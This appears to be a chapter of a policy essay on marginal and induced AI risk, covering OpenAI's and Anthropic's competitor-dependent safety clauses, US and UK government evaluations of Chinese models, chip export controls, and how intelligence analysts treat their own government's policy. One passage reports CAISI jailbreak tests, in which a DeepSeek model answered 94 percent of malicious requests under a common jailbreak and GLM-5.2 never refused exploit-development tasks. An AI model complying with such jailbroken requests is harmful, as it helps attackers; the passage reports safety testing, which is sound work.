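Even perfect assessments might not prevent standards from falling. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the sudden version, one company abandons a precaution and others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. In the gradual version, many companies make decisions that each add a little risk and look justified on their own, but no regulator or other body tracks the total.

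A simple calculation illustrates the gradual version. Suppose ten releases follow one another, from one company or several, and each may add 5 percent to the current level of risk. If the level starts at 100, the first release raises it to 105 and the second to 110.25. After the tenth, it is:

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

Risk has risen by 63 percent, although every release passed the same test. Each increase is also larger than the last, because it is 5 percent of a higher level. The first release added 5 units, and the tenth added almost 8.

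With a fixed baseline, the rise would be obvious. If companies had to keep risk within 5 percent of the original level, the second release would fail. Even a limit of 50 percent would stop the ninth, which takes the level to 155. A fixed baseline does put careful companies at a disadvantage, since a competitor could use up most of the allowance before they release anything. That is a good reason to measure each company's own contribution as well, but a company can do that without resetting the baseline after every release.

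Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned in June 2025 that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that common practices might help.

### OpenAI's clause

The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, in the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has more conditions than the other companies' clauses. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival's system has "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own in that area, provided that it:

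- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its protections in response to any one competitor, but not how far it can weaken them over time. If the competitor weakens its protections again, OpenAI may do the same, as long as it keeps its own slightly stronger and judges each increase in risk to be small. The public acknowledgment is a stronger safeguard because critics would at least know that OpenAI had weakened its protections.

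OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors' models in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about the safeguards on other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't set the same standard of confirmation for this judgment and doesn't promise to announce when a competitor's model has influenced it. The comparison could therefore affect a release without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk section.

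This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI may soon replace it. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and still referred readers to the April 2025 update. In that update, OpenAI had said it expected to revise the framework before any of its models became that capable.

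### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not establish adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a new structure, which it has since revised several times. The latest version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

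Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally", and attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on what everyone does and no company can secure it alone. It says the old policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This slightly overstates how strict the old policy was, because it had contained an exception based on comparison with competitors since October 2024. That comparison is now part of the reason for the new policy's design.

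The section on "Marginal risk and ecosystem analysis" applies only under two conditions. Anthropic must have determined that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and it must be justifying its decision to go ahead partly by marginal risk. It then has to address four subjects:

1. how its current and future models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors
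2. how these comparisons affected its risk assessment
3. the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
4. what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, including its contacts with policymakers and other developers

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to estimate the absolute risk remaining for each threat and to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when it adds little to them. These rules make gradual erosion easier to notice.

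However, Anthropic can satisfy all four requirements without examining how its own conduct changes its competitors' models or protections. For example, it would report that a competitor is three months behind, but not whether the competitor would be six months behind if Anthropic had released less. The third and fourth requirements let it describe helpful influence, such as its advocacy for regulation. It could discuss harmful influence under a general heading for other material considerations, and it has discussed acceleration in its risk reports without this section requiring it. But the policy doesn't require that discussion in the one situation where Anthropic would be relying on its competitors' behavior to justify going ahead.

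The same assumption appears in a footnote, where Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of those risks may well be unavoidable, but the company conceded in its February report that it may be speeding up other developers, and it could have avoided any risk that results from that.

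### The commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay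 to do so.

The first two promises may soon matter. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold because of what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

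But neither promise covers the most difficult case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown protections. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unless "soon" means a very short time, Anthropic would struggle to claim a clear lead. It would also struggle to find strong evidence about every competitor when some publish little about their safeguards. In other cases, Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing.

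Here, Anthropic does consider its influence on other developers. It says commitments like these may help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom if other developers invest in showing they are safe. Anthropic has a duty to match the strong protections a competitor demonstrates, but the incentive reverses when a competitor reveals nothing, because that can release Anthropic from the duty.

### The case against pausing alone

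The argument for all these clauses starts from the fact that the public faces the total risk from AI, whichever company creates it. If a careful developer stops, its customers, investors and researchers can move to developers that continue. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and much of its influence over regulation. A promise to stop could also encourage a less careful competitor, which would know in advance that it could take the lead by continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

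This argument is correct under plausible conditions. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each serve half of all users. Expected harm would be 2 units a year if the careful one served everybody and 6 if the careless one did, so the current total is 1 + 3 = 4. If the careful developer pauses and all its users switch to the careless one, the pause raises expected harm to 6.

If none of them switch, however, harm falls to 3, and if exactly a third switch, it stays at 4. The effect of the pause also depends on how the careless developer reacts. If it uses the reduced pressure to improve its protections, so that serving everybody would cause only 4 units of harm, then the pause adds no harm even if every user switches. If it rushes to win the new customers, the pause becomes harder to justify.

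The case against one company pausing alone is therefore a claim about induced risk, because it depends on how other companies, their customers and their investors would respond. It needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that a release speeds up competitors. Anthropic doesn't estimate these responses in its policy. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

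Anthropic also can't easily assume that its competitors won't react to what it does, because its strategy depends on influencing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract employees and customers. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls such effects "very strong", but concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". He considers the strategy a success overall but doesn't estimate how the spread of responsible practices compares with the acceleration.

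Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach induces others to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still raise others' standards, though less effectively. This weakens the case for staying in the lead, since a company that fell to second would lose only part of its good influence and might accelerate the field less.

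Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that the argument has limits. Lotz reports that no security incident forced the company's recent six-week delay, and Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial" in the current race. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic evidently believes that it can slow down alone for some weeks without letting less careful developers take the lead, though a year-long pause could still let them do so. At some length in between, pausing alone may start to do more harm than good, but finding that point would require estimating how quickly competitors take advantage of a delay.

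## What government AI assessments say about the government's own policies

In their public assessments of foreign AI, US and British officials say little about how their own governments' policies affect it. Exceptions include one sentence by the US intelligence agencies about how American success affects rivals.

### The US Annual Threat Assessment

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to describe the main dangers to the country in an unclassified *Annual Threat Assessment*. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year, and covers AI in about one of its 34 pages. The agencies write that militaries have used AI to help choose targets in recent conflicts, that autonomous systems need careful engineering before wide deployment, and that China is the most capable competitor and aims to overtake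 the United States by 2030.

On that page, the agencies assess American influence when they write that other major countries are trying to develop rival AI industries because the United States leads in AI and chip design. Elsewhere, they write that China is accelerating its efforts to rely less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, but they don't mention US controls on chip exports to China, an obvious reason for those efforts. They attribute the rivals' response to American success, which no government would want to give up, rather than to export rules it could change.

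The agencies do discuss the effects of US policy on other subjects. They judge that Russia will probably withstand Western sanctions and export controls, but with larger deficits, too little civilian investment and deeper dependence on China. They also write that improvements to American satellite systems will pose a "security dilemma" to competitors, in which one side's protection looks like a threat to the other, and will probably encourage them to pursue new weapons. The passage on Russia covers both the success and the limits of export controls in a single paragraph, and the agencies could have written a similar one about chips and China without changing the document's format. The convention that intelligence analysts do not judge policy can't fully explain why they didn't, since they could have described China's response, as they described Russia's, without saying whether the controls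 were wise.

The assessment's topics also change from year to year. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the 2024 edition warned of authoritarian governments using AI for fake content and repression, while the 2026 edition has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference. Between the two editions, the Trump administration dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. The timing suggests a connection, but the agencies may have dropped the subject for lack of space, so one omission can't show that officials avoid topics that are awkward for current policy.

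### The US evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center published the evaluations discussed here under its old name.

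NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a broad mandate that includes assessing American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. An analyst could reasonably study the effect of export controls as part of assessing that competition. But the center has an interest in the competition it assesses, because it must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

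CAISI's evaluations are mostly careful measurements of what a rival's model can do. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to train for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model from February.

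CAISI also tests how well Chinese models resist misuse. According to its announcement of a September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more robust in some respects. The model refused most malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits.

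In the notation used earlier, these measurements help to estimate rᵢ, the risk per unit of a rival's behavior, but they don't measure Δbᵢ, the change in that behavior caused by American policy. They can show how dangerous a Chinese model may be and how far behind it is, but not whether the United States delayed or sped up its arrival.

CAISI does make causal claims about Chinese AI. In its DeepSeek announcement, it wrote that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model had "driven adoption" of Chinese models, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Two months later, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI saw signs of "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier, but didn't discuss the causes.

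The context section of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers developer Z.ai's founding, its stock market listing, its 2025 revenue of $105 million, and the roughly tenfold rise in its market value after the listing. CAISI doesn't mention there that its parent, the Commerce Department, had put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so readers can't tell that the company made its progress under direct American restrictions.

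Another American restriction may have increased demand for the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens. The newsletter argues that such limits make freely downloadable Chinese models more attractive. Z.ai must have started building the model before the restriction, but the restriction could still have changed who used it.

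Judging by CAISI's own figures, this might matter for safety. Suppose a limit on access leads people to send 1,000 jailbroken malicious requests to the DeepSeek model from the 2025 test instead of to an American one. At the rates CAISI measured, the number answered would rise from 80 to 940. The restriction might still be worthwhile if the American model's 80 answers could do far more damage than DeepSeek's 940, but officials would need to compare the harm from each.

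Politicians also interpret CAISI's results. In the DeepSeek announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and credited the president's AI Action Plan with making the evaluation possible. A week later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, used the same evaluation to argue that DeepSeek's progress under American pressure showed the chip controls were insufficient (FDD, 2025). Someone who thinks the pressure made DeepSeek more efficient could cite the same progress. CAISI's measurements fit all three interpretations because they include no estimate of how DeepSeek would have done without the controls.

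### Britain's institute and the International AI Safety Report

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. For two years, it shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends, intended to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what AI can do. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence among its subjects. None of these is about how British policy affects developers.

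This omission matters less than it would in a US government assessment. Britain doesn't control the supply of the most advanced chips, and a change in its rules would probably have little effect on DeepSeek or Moonshot. Britain influences developers partly through the tests themselves. If the institute tells a company about a weakness and the company fixes it, a later finding that safeguards have improved partly reflects the institute's own work. That influence is helpful, but readers need to know about it to judge whether companies would have improved on their own.

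*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint British and American study, examined what an attacker could do with Moonshot's newest model. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The study covered only cyber capabilities, so the testers had no reason to discuss chip policy.

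The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a different kind of sponsor. The series grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and several international bodies nominated its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs a large group of independent experts. Their task is to summarize the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks, without recommending particular policies.

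The International AI Safety Report has no single sponsoring government whose policies it could examine. Its first edition, in January 2025, covered induced risk as a general problem by describing how competition leads companies or countries to spend less on safety. That description doesn't show how much a particular government's subsidies or export rules contribute. A panel with members from rival countries may also find it easier to agree on the general point than on whose policy is making the race worse, though its mandate doesn't prevent it from summarizing published research on that question.

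### Chip export controls as a test case

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. Supporters argue that training and running the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so a country that can't buy or make enough of them will fall behind. Critics argue that the controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and government money, and give AI engineers a reason to use chips more efficiently.

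These claims are compatible. The controls could cost Chinese developers a year of progress and give them back four months of it through better methods. They could also slow China for several years and then, once its factories catch up, leave the United States with less influence than before. The disagreement is about the size and timing of each effect, and a single measurement of how far China is behind can't settle it:

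measured lag = lag without controls + delay from controls − progress prompted by controls

The eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 is consistent with the controls having either widened or narrowed the American lead. If China would have been four months behind without the controls, and they delayed it by six months but prompted two months' worth of new progress, the lag is 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 months, and the controls widened the lead by four months. If China would have been ten months behind without them, and they delayed it by one month but prompted three months' worth of progress, the lag is 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 months, and the controls narrowed the lead by two months.

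DeepSeek has become the usual example for both sides. Its researchers wrote that training the V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed and that advanced AI didn't need many advanced chips. In 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the House science committee that he saw some merit in parts of the first conclusion but rejected the second. The $5.6 million covered only the final successful training run, not the hundreds of experiments that made it possible.

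Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules by reducing the speed at which chips exchange data, and the United States banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the slower connections, which supports the claim that controls encourage efficient methods. But they did so with large numbers of powerful chips that the rules had allowed, so V3 provides little evidence of what a stricter control would have achieved.

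Changes in cost are just as hard to interpret. In September 2025, CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests. The shift is consistent with scarce chips forcing DeepSeek to economize, but the two comparisons used different models and tests. CAISI also used the prices companies charge, which can be set below cost to win customers.

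Trade figures have the same problem. *Did the U.S. Just Lose Its AI Advantage to China?* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), an interview with the center's Daniel Remler, starts from a rise of more than 56 percent in Chinese trade in AI-related computing hardware in the first half of 2026. The interviewer asks whether this means that American policy is falling short or that China is benefiting from worldwide demand. Some of the growth would have happened under any American policy, and the total doesn't show how much.

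### Official bodies that examine the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules, so it has the most direct reason to study their effects. In June 2025, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but warned that China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. His testimony covered both the shortage and the growing domestic industry, but the output figure doesn't show how many chips Huawei would have made if China could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

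The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires part of this analysis in a related case. Officials who identify "emerging and foundational" technologies for control must consider foreign development of the technology, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls limit its spread abroad. The act doesn't explicitly require them to consider whether a control would make foreign substitutes arrive sooner.

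Congressional committees examine the policy more openly. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that DeepSeek appeared to rely on Nvidia chips and reportedly used tens of thousands that are now restricted. The committee also thought the company had very likely distilled American models. If the committee is right, some of DeepSeek's progress came from leaks in the export controls and from copying, rather than from efficiency gains that the controls forced. The committee recommended broader controls and stricter enforcement. None of its four main findings covered whether the controls had led DeepSeek to develop more efficient methods, which would affect how much good broader controls would do.

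Three other bodies work for Congress, outside the agencies that run the policy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the chip rules in December 2024, focusing mainly on how the Commerce Department introduced them and what trouble companies had complying. The Congressional Research Service writes neutral briefings for members, and its work on chip controls presents the arguments about both effects without quantifying either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports every year on the security consequences of trade with China and recommends policy changes, so judging policy is part of its job.

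A U.S. Senate bill, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), would improve the evidence by requiring reports on Chinese chip designers. These would include how fast their chips run AI models, what each unit of output costs, how many chips they made in the previous year, and how many they expect to make next. Several years of these figures would show whether Chinese production sped up after a rule changed. Analysts would still have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of growing demand and of Chinese subsidies, some of which predate the rule. They would also have to account for gaps in the rules, since the United States restricts some important chipmaking tools only for certain Chinese companies.

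Members of Congress can therefore find both claims in official documents, but none of the documents described here includes an estimate of both effects on the same scale, such as months of Chinese progress. Without one, members can't tell whether the gain from slowing China is larger than the loss.

### Missing, secret or done elsewhere

The missing estimate has several possible explanations, not all of which reflect badly on the officials involved. Sometimes the subject is outside a document's purpose. A joint test of one model's hacking ability, for example, doesn't need to discuss trade policy. This explanation is weaker for CAISI as a whole because its mandate includes the state of international competition.

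Another office may be studying the effects of the export controls. CAISI and the bureau that runs the controls belong to the same department, and it makes sense for one to measure Chinese models while the other studies the rules. But somebody has to combine the results. Otherwise, one official could know that GLM-5.2 is six months behind and another could know how many restricted chips reached China, without either knowing what the controls accomplished.

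Secrecy is another plausible reason for the omission. The intelligence agencies offer policymakers additional information "in a classified setting", and the British institute kept most of its results out of public view for two years. A detailed public estimate of how the chip controls hurt China would help Beijing decide where to direct its money, and might reveal how American agencies got the information. The agencies did publish a brief judgment about controls on Russia, so secrecy would not necessarily prevent them from publishing a similar one about China. But the public documents can't rule out a thorough classified assessment of both effects.

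Another possibility is that nobody has done the analysis. This is the most serious explanation and the hardest to establish from outside, because an office that never did the analysis would publish the same thing as one that did it in secret. An auditor with the right clearances could find out by asking for the assessment. The Senate bill suggests that some legislators want better data than they now get, but the agencies may already have that data, and the legislators may want it reported regularly or made public.

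## How intelligence analysts treat their own government's policy

US intelligence agencies have a long-standing convention that analysts inform policy but do not judge it. An analyst may tell the president how strong a foreign army is, but not whether attacking it would be wise. The convention helps keep analysts from becoming advocates. It also discourages them from asking how foreign governments will respond to US actions, although that is largely a factual question. The agencies have sometimes answered it anyway, and historical records show how good some of those answers were and how policymakers received them.

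### Distance and closeness

Sherman Kent chaired the board that prepared the agencies' joint estimates from 1952 to 1967. Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, calls Kent's book on strategic intelligence probably the most influential ever written on American intelligence analysis. Kent argued that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know their needs, but not so close as to lose their objectivity. An analyst who helps design a policy has a stake in its success and may find it harder to report that the policy is failing.

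Kent still wanted analysts to have influence. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* quotes Kent's three wishes for the profession: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. Keeping their distance helps analysts to be believed, because policymakers have little reason to believe analysts who seem to be promoting a policy.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book in 1949, objected that this approach treated the future like a tape already printed inside a machine, which analysts only had to read. He thought leaders needed to know how they could change events, so analysts should study the effects of American action too. In the earlier notation, Kendall wanted estimates of Δbᵢ, how much one's own choice changes another actor's behavior.

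Robert Gates, who became director of the CIA in 1991, made the best-known later case for much more contact between analysts and policymakers. In *Estimative Intelligence*, Ford (1993) quotes his complaint that the two groups were "hugely ignorant of the realities and complexities of each other's worlds". Gates wanted more contact because analysts who don't know what officials are considering may answer questions that officials aren't asking.

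Ford, a former acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces the agencies' joint assessments, gives another reason for closeness. American actions are part of the situation analysts are trying to understand, but analysts often don't know about the most sensitive ones. If they don't know about a secret US naval operation, they can't recognize a foreign navy's response to it. Ford thinks policymakers can fairly criticize estimates that seem to have been written without knowledge of the role US policy is playing. He also writes that policymakers have long rated the State Department's small intelligence bureau highly, partly because its staff often know more about US policy than analysts at the CIA or in the military.

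Analysts can work closely with policymakers without choosing the policy. *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, a CIA paper Davis wrote before the 2003 Iraq war, argues that analysts may identify possible initiatives and compare their benefits and drawbacks, provided that policymakers make the choice and take responsibility for it. Davis cites a former head of CIA analysis who compared the analyst to a scout, whose job is to study the opposing team so that the coach can plan the game, not to predict the final score. A scout who knows the coach's plan can also say how the opponents usually respond to such plays, which may be more useful than a description of their players.

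The convention can still prevent this kind of work. Richard Betts, a political scientist who has advised the agencies for decades, writes in the essay collection *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) that US intelligence in general "is not supposed to assess American capabilities or intentions or to ...". Officials have sometimes bent or overlooked this norm, but anyone who fears that an assessment will challenge a favored policy can invoke it. Betts adds that the military usually opposes letting civilian agencies judge military capability, so analysts who want to compare the two sides of a conflict face that opposition as well as the norm.

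### Goodman's charge

Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst who testified against Gates's nomination in 1991, thinks the convention often makes the annual threat assessments, the agencies' most public document, unreliable. Writing in CounterPunch as the Biden administration prepared to leave Afghanistan, he argued that the assessments don't mention the most important variables in world affairs, "the policies and actions of the United States". For example, the agencies had named China's challenge to the United States as a reason to expect more conflict without mentioning the large American military presence in the western Pacific.

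Goodman overstates his case. In the same article, he complains that the intelligence chiefs had warned Congress that leaving Afghanistan would weaken American efforts against terrorism. He thought they were wrong, but they were still judging the effect of a US policy. The agencies' 2026 assessment also covers the effects of Western sanctions on Russia, as described earlier. When Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented that assessment to the Senate, she said Iran's government appeared "intact but largely degraded by Operation Epic Fury", the American and Israeli military campaign, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran's government appears intact if degraded, US spy chief says* (2026). She also forecast how Iran would respond to the campaign, saying that a hostile regime, if it survived, would start a years-long effort to rebuild its missile and drone forces.

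A weaker and more convincing version of the charge is that the agencies discuss the effects of some US policies but leave out others, such as the chip controls on China, and that readers can't tell why.

### Pressure, anticipation and unasked questions

Analysis is politicized when pressure, or the anticipation of it, bends it toward what policymakers or managers want. Davis's definition also covers conspicuously careless work that slants an assessment, even if nobody intended the slant. But it excludes cases where policymakers demand better evidence, ask for a second look, or replace the analysts' question with one they prefer, which are normal parts of a policymaker's job. Replacing the question can still remove an awkward subject. If an official asks how far China is behind in AI but never asks how export controls have changed the gap, analysts can do honest work and still leave out the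 effect of the controls.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner describes several kinds of politicization in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). Leaders can politicize intelligence directly, by pressuring analysts or appointing compliant ones, or indirectly, by signaling which conclusions they would welcome. Widely shared assumptions can limit what analysts consider reasonable to say. Analysts may also slant their work to help their careers, and agencies may do so to protect their budgets or undermine a policy they dislike. Rovner also counts the partisan use of intelligence and blaming analysts for policy failures as politicization. He argues that leaders are most likely to apply pressure when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and need support against domestic critics.

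Betts and his Columbia colleague Robert Jervis both warned against blaming too much on politicization. In *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), Betts treats Kent's position as a wise warning but prefers Gates's as a general rule, because analysis that never affects a decision has little value. He accepts that analysts must fit their work to policymakers' concerns without changing their conclusions. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argues that political pressure was not the main cause of the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed it too, and the CIA resisted the strongest pressure, which concerned Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaeda. He puts more weight on plausible assumptions that nobody had tested. Goodman, by contrast, blames pressure from the Bush administration for the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons.

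An assessment can omit the effects of its own side's policy for any of three reasons:

- **Pressure from above.** A superior demands a different answer or punishes an unwelcome one. In 2025, Gabbard fired the NIC's acting chair after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelan immigrants, according to Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*.
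- **Anticipation of pressure.** Analysts avoid a conclusion because they expect trouble, even though nobody has told them to. Two former officials and a current one said that some analysts now take care not to contradict the White House, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. The officials did not say which topics the analysts avoid. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching analysts to keep silent. She lost her own job at the White House last year, so she has direct experience and also a grievance.
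- **A rule about the subject.** Analysts don't assess the policy because they, or the officials who assign their work, consider it outside their job.

Only a rule against assessing their own government's policy can keep analysts silent about it without anyone distorting anything. Pressure and anticipation both lead someone to change or withhold an honest judgment. Under the rule, analysts can sincerely believe everything they write, and they have no conclusion to hide because they never reached one. An investigator who looks only for altered drafts will therefore find nothing wrong.

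Outsiders could tell these causes apart if they could see how analysts respond when someone with authority asks the question. Analysts who had only been following a rule should answer frankly, while frightened analysts may still slant their answers. The causes can also mix. Davis recalls a senior official who complained that every assessment showing a flaw in an administration initiative amounted to policymaking, because it gave Congress a reason not to fund the initiative. If managers accept that argument, the rule against judging policy becomes a way to suppress unwelcome findings about it.

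### Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, US officials repeatedly asked the agencies how communist governments would react to particular American moves. The agencies replied in special national intelligence estimates, which they wrote for urgent questions. Analysts could follow the convention in these estimates because they could describe the likely reaction to a move without having to say whether the move was a good idea.

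In May 1964, analysts assessed how North Vietnam might respond to gradually increasing threats and attacks. They thought its leaders might reduce the fighting in the South for a while and save the insurgency for later, though they also saw a risk of escalation. This assessment was fairly encouraging for supporters of bombing, but it proved too hopeful. North Vietnam was sending regular army units south by the end of the year, and the war grew after sustained American bombing began in 1965.

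In July 1965, analysts were told to assume that the United States would increase its forces in South Vietnam to about 175,000 by November. They expected the communists to build up their own forces rather than give way. Five days after their estimate, President Lyndon Johnson announced a large increase, and North Vietnam kept sending reinforcements.

Ford considers the agencies' overall record on Indochina remarkably good, with exceptions such as underestimating the supplies that reached the insurgents through Cambodia. He had been a senior member of the office that wrote the estimates, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he can cite the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, whose writers had less reason to flatter the CIA. They concluded that the agencies had repeatedly and accurately warned that American goals were out of reach or "likely to provoke costly reactions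 from the enemy", which are induced risks.

Policymakers did not welcome the warnings. Ford writes that they were usually much more optimistic than the analysts and sometimes pressed analysts to support the policy. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was a partial exception. According to Betts, he came to distrust the military's own intelligence and asked the CIA for independent assessments, which few other defense secretaries have done. But asking for independent advice did not mean he could or would follow it. Ford observes that officials generally resist unwelcome analysis more as they become more committed to a policy. An estimate of how others will react to a policy is therefore most likely to matter before leaders announce it.

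### The 1983 war scare

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and US forces had been testing Soviet defenses with naval exercises and flights near Soviet territory. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert.

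American analysts had to decide whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack or whether their warnings of war were mostly propaganda, meant to turn Western Europeans against new American missiles. In a special estimate in May 1984, the analysts wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

This answer suited current policy because, if the Soviet fear was not genuine, American exercises had not caused it and there was less reason to change them. President Ronald Reagan seems to have been less sure. He had written in his diary shortly after the exercise that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that Washington should tell them nobody intended one.

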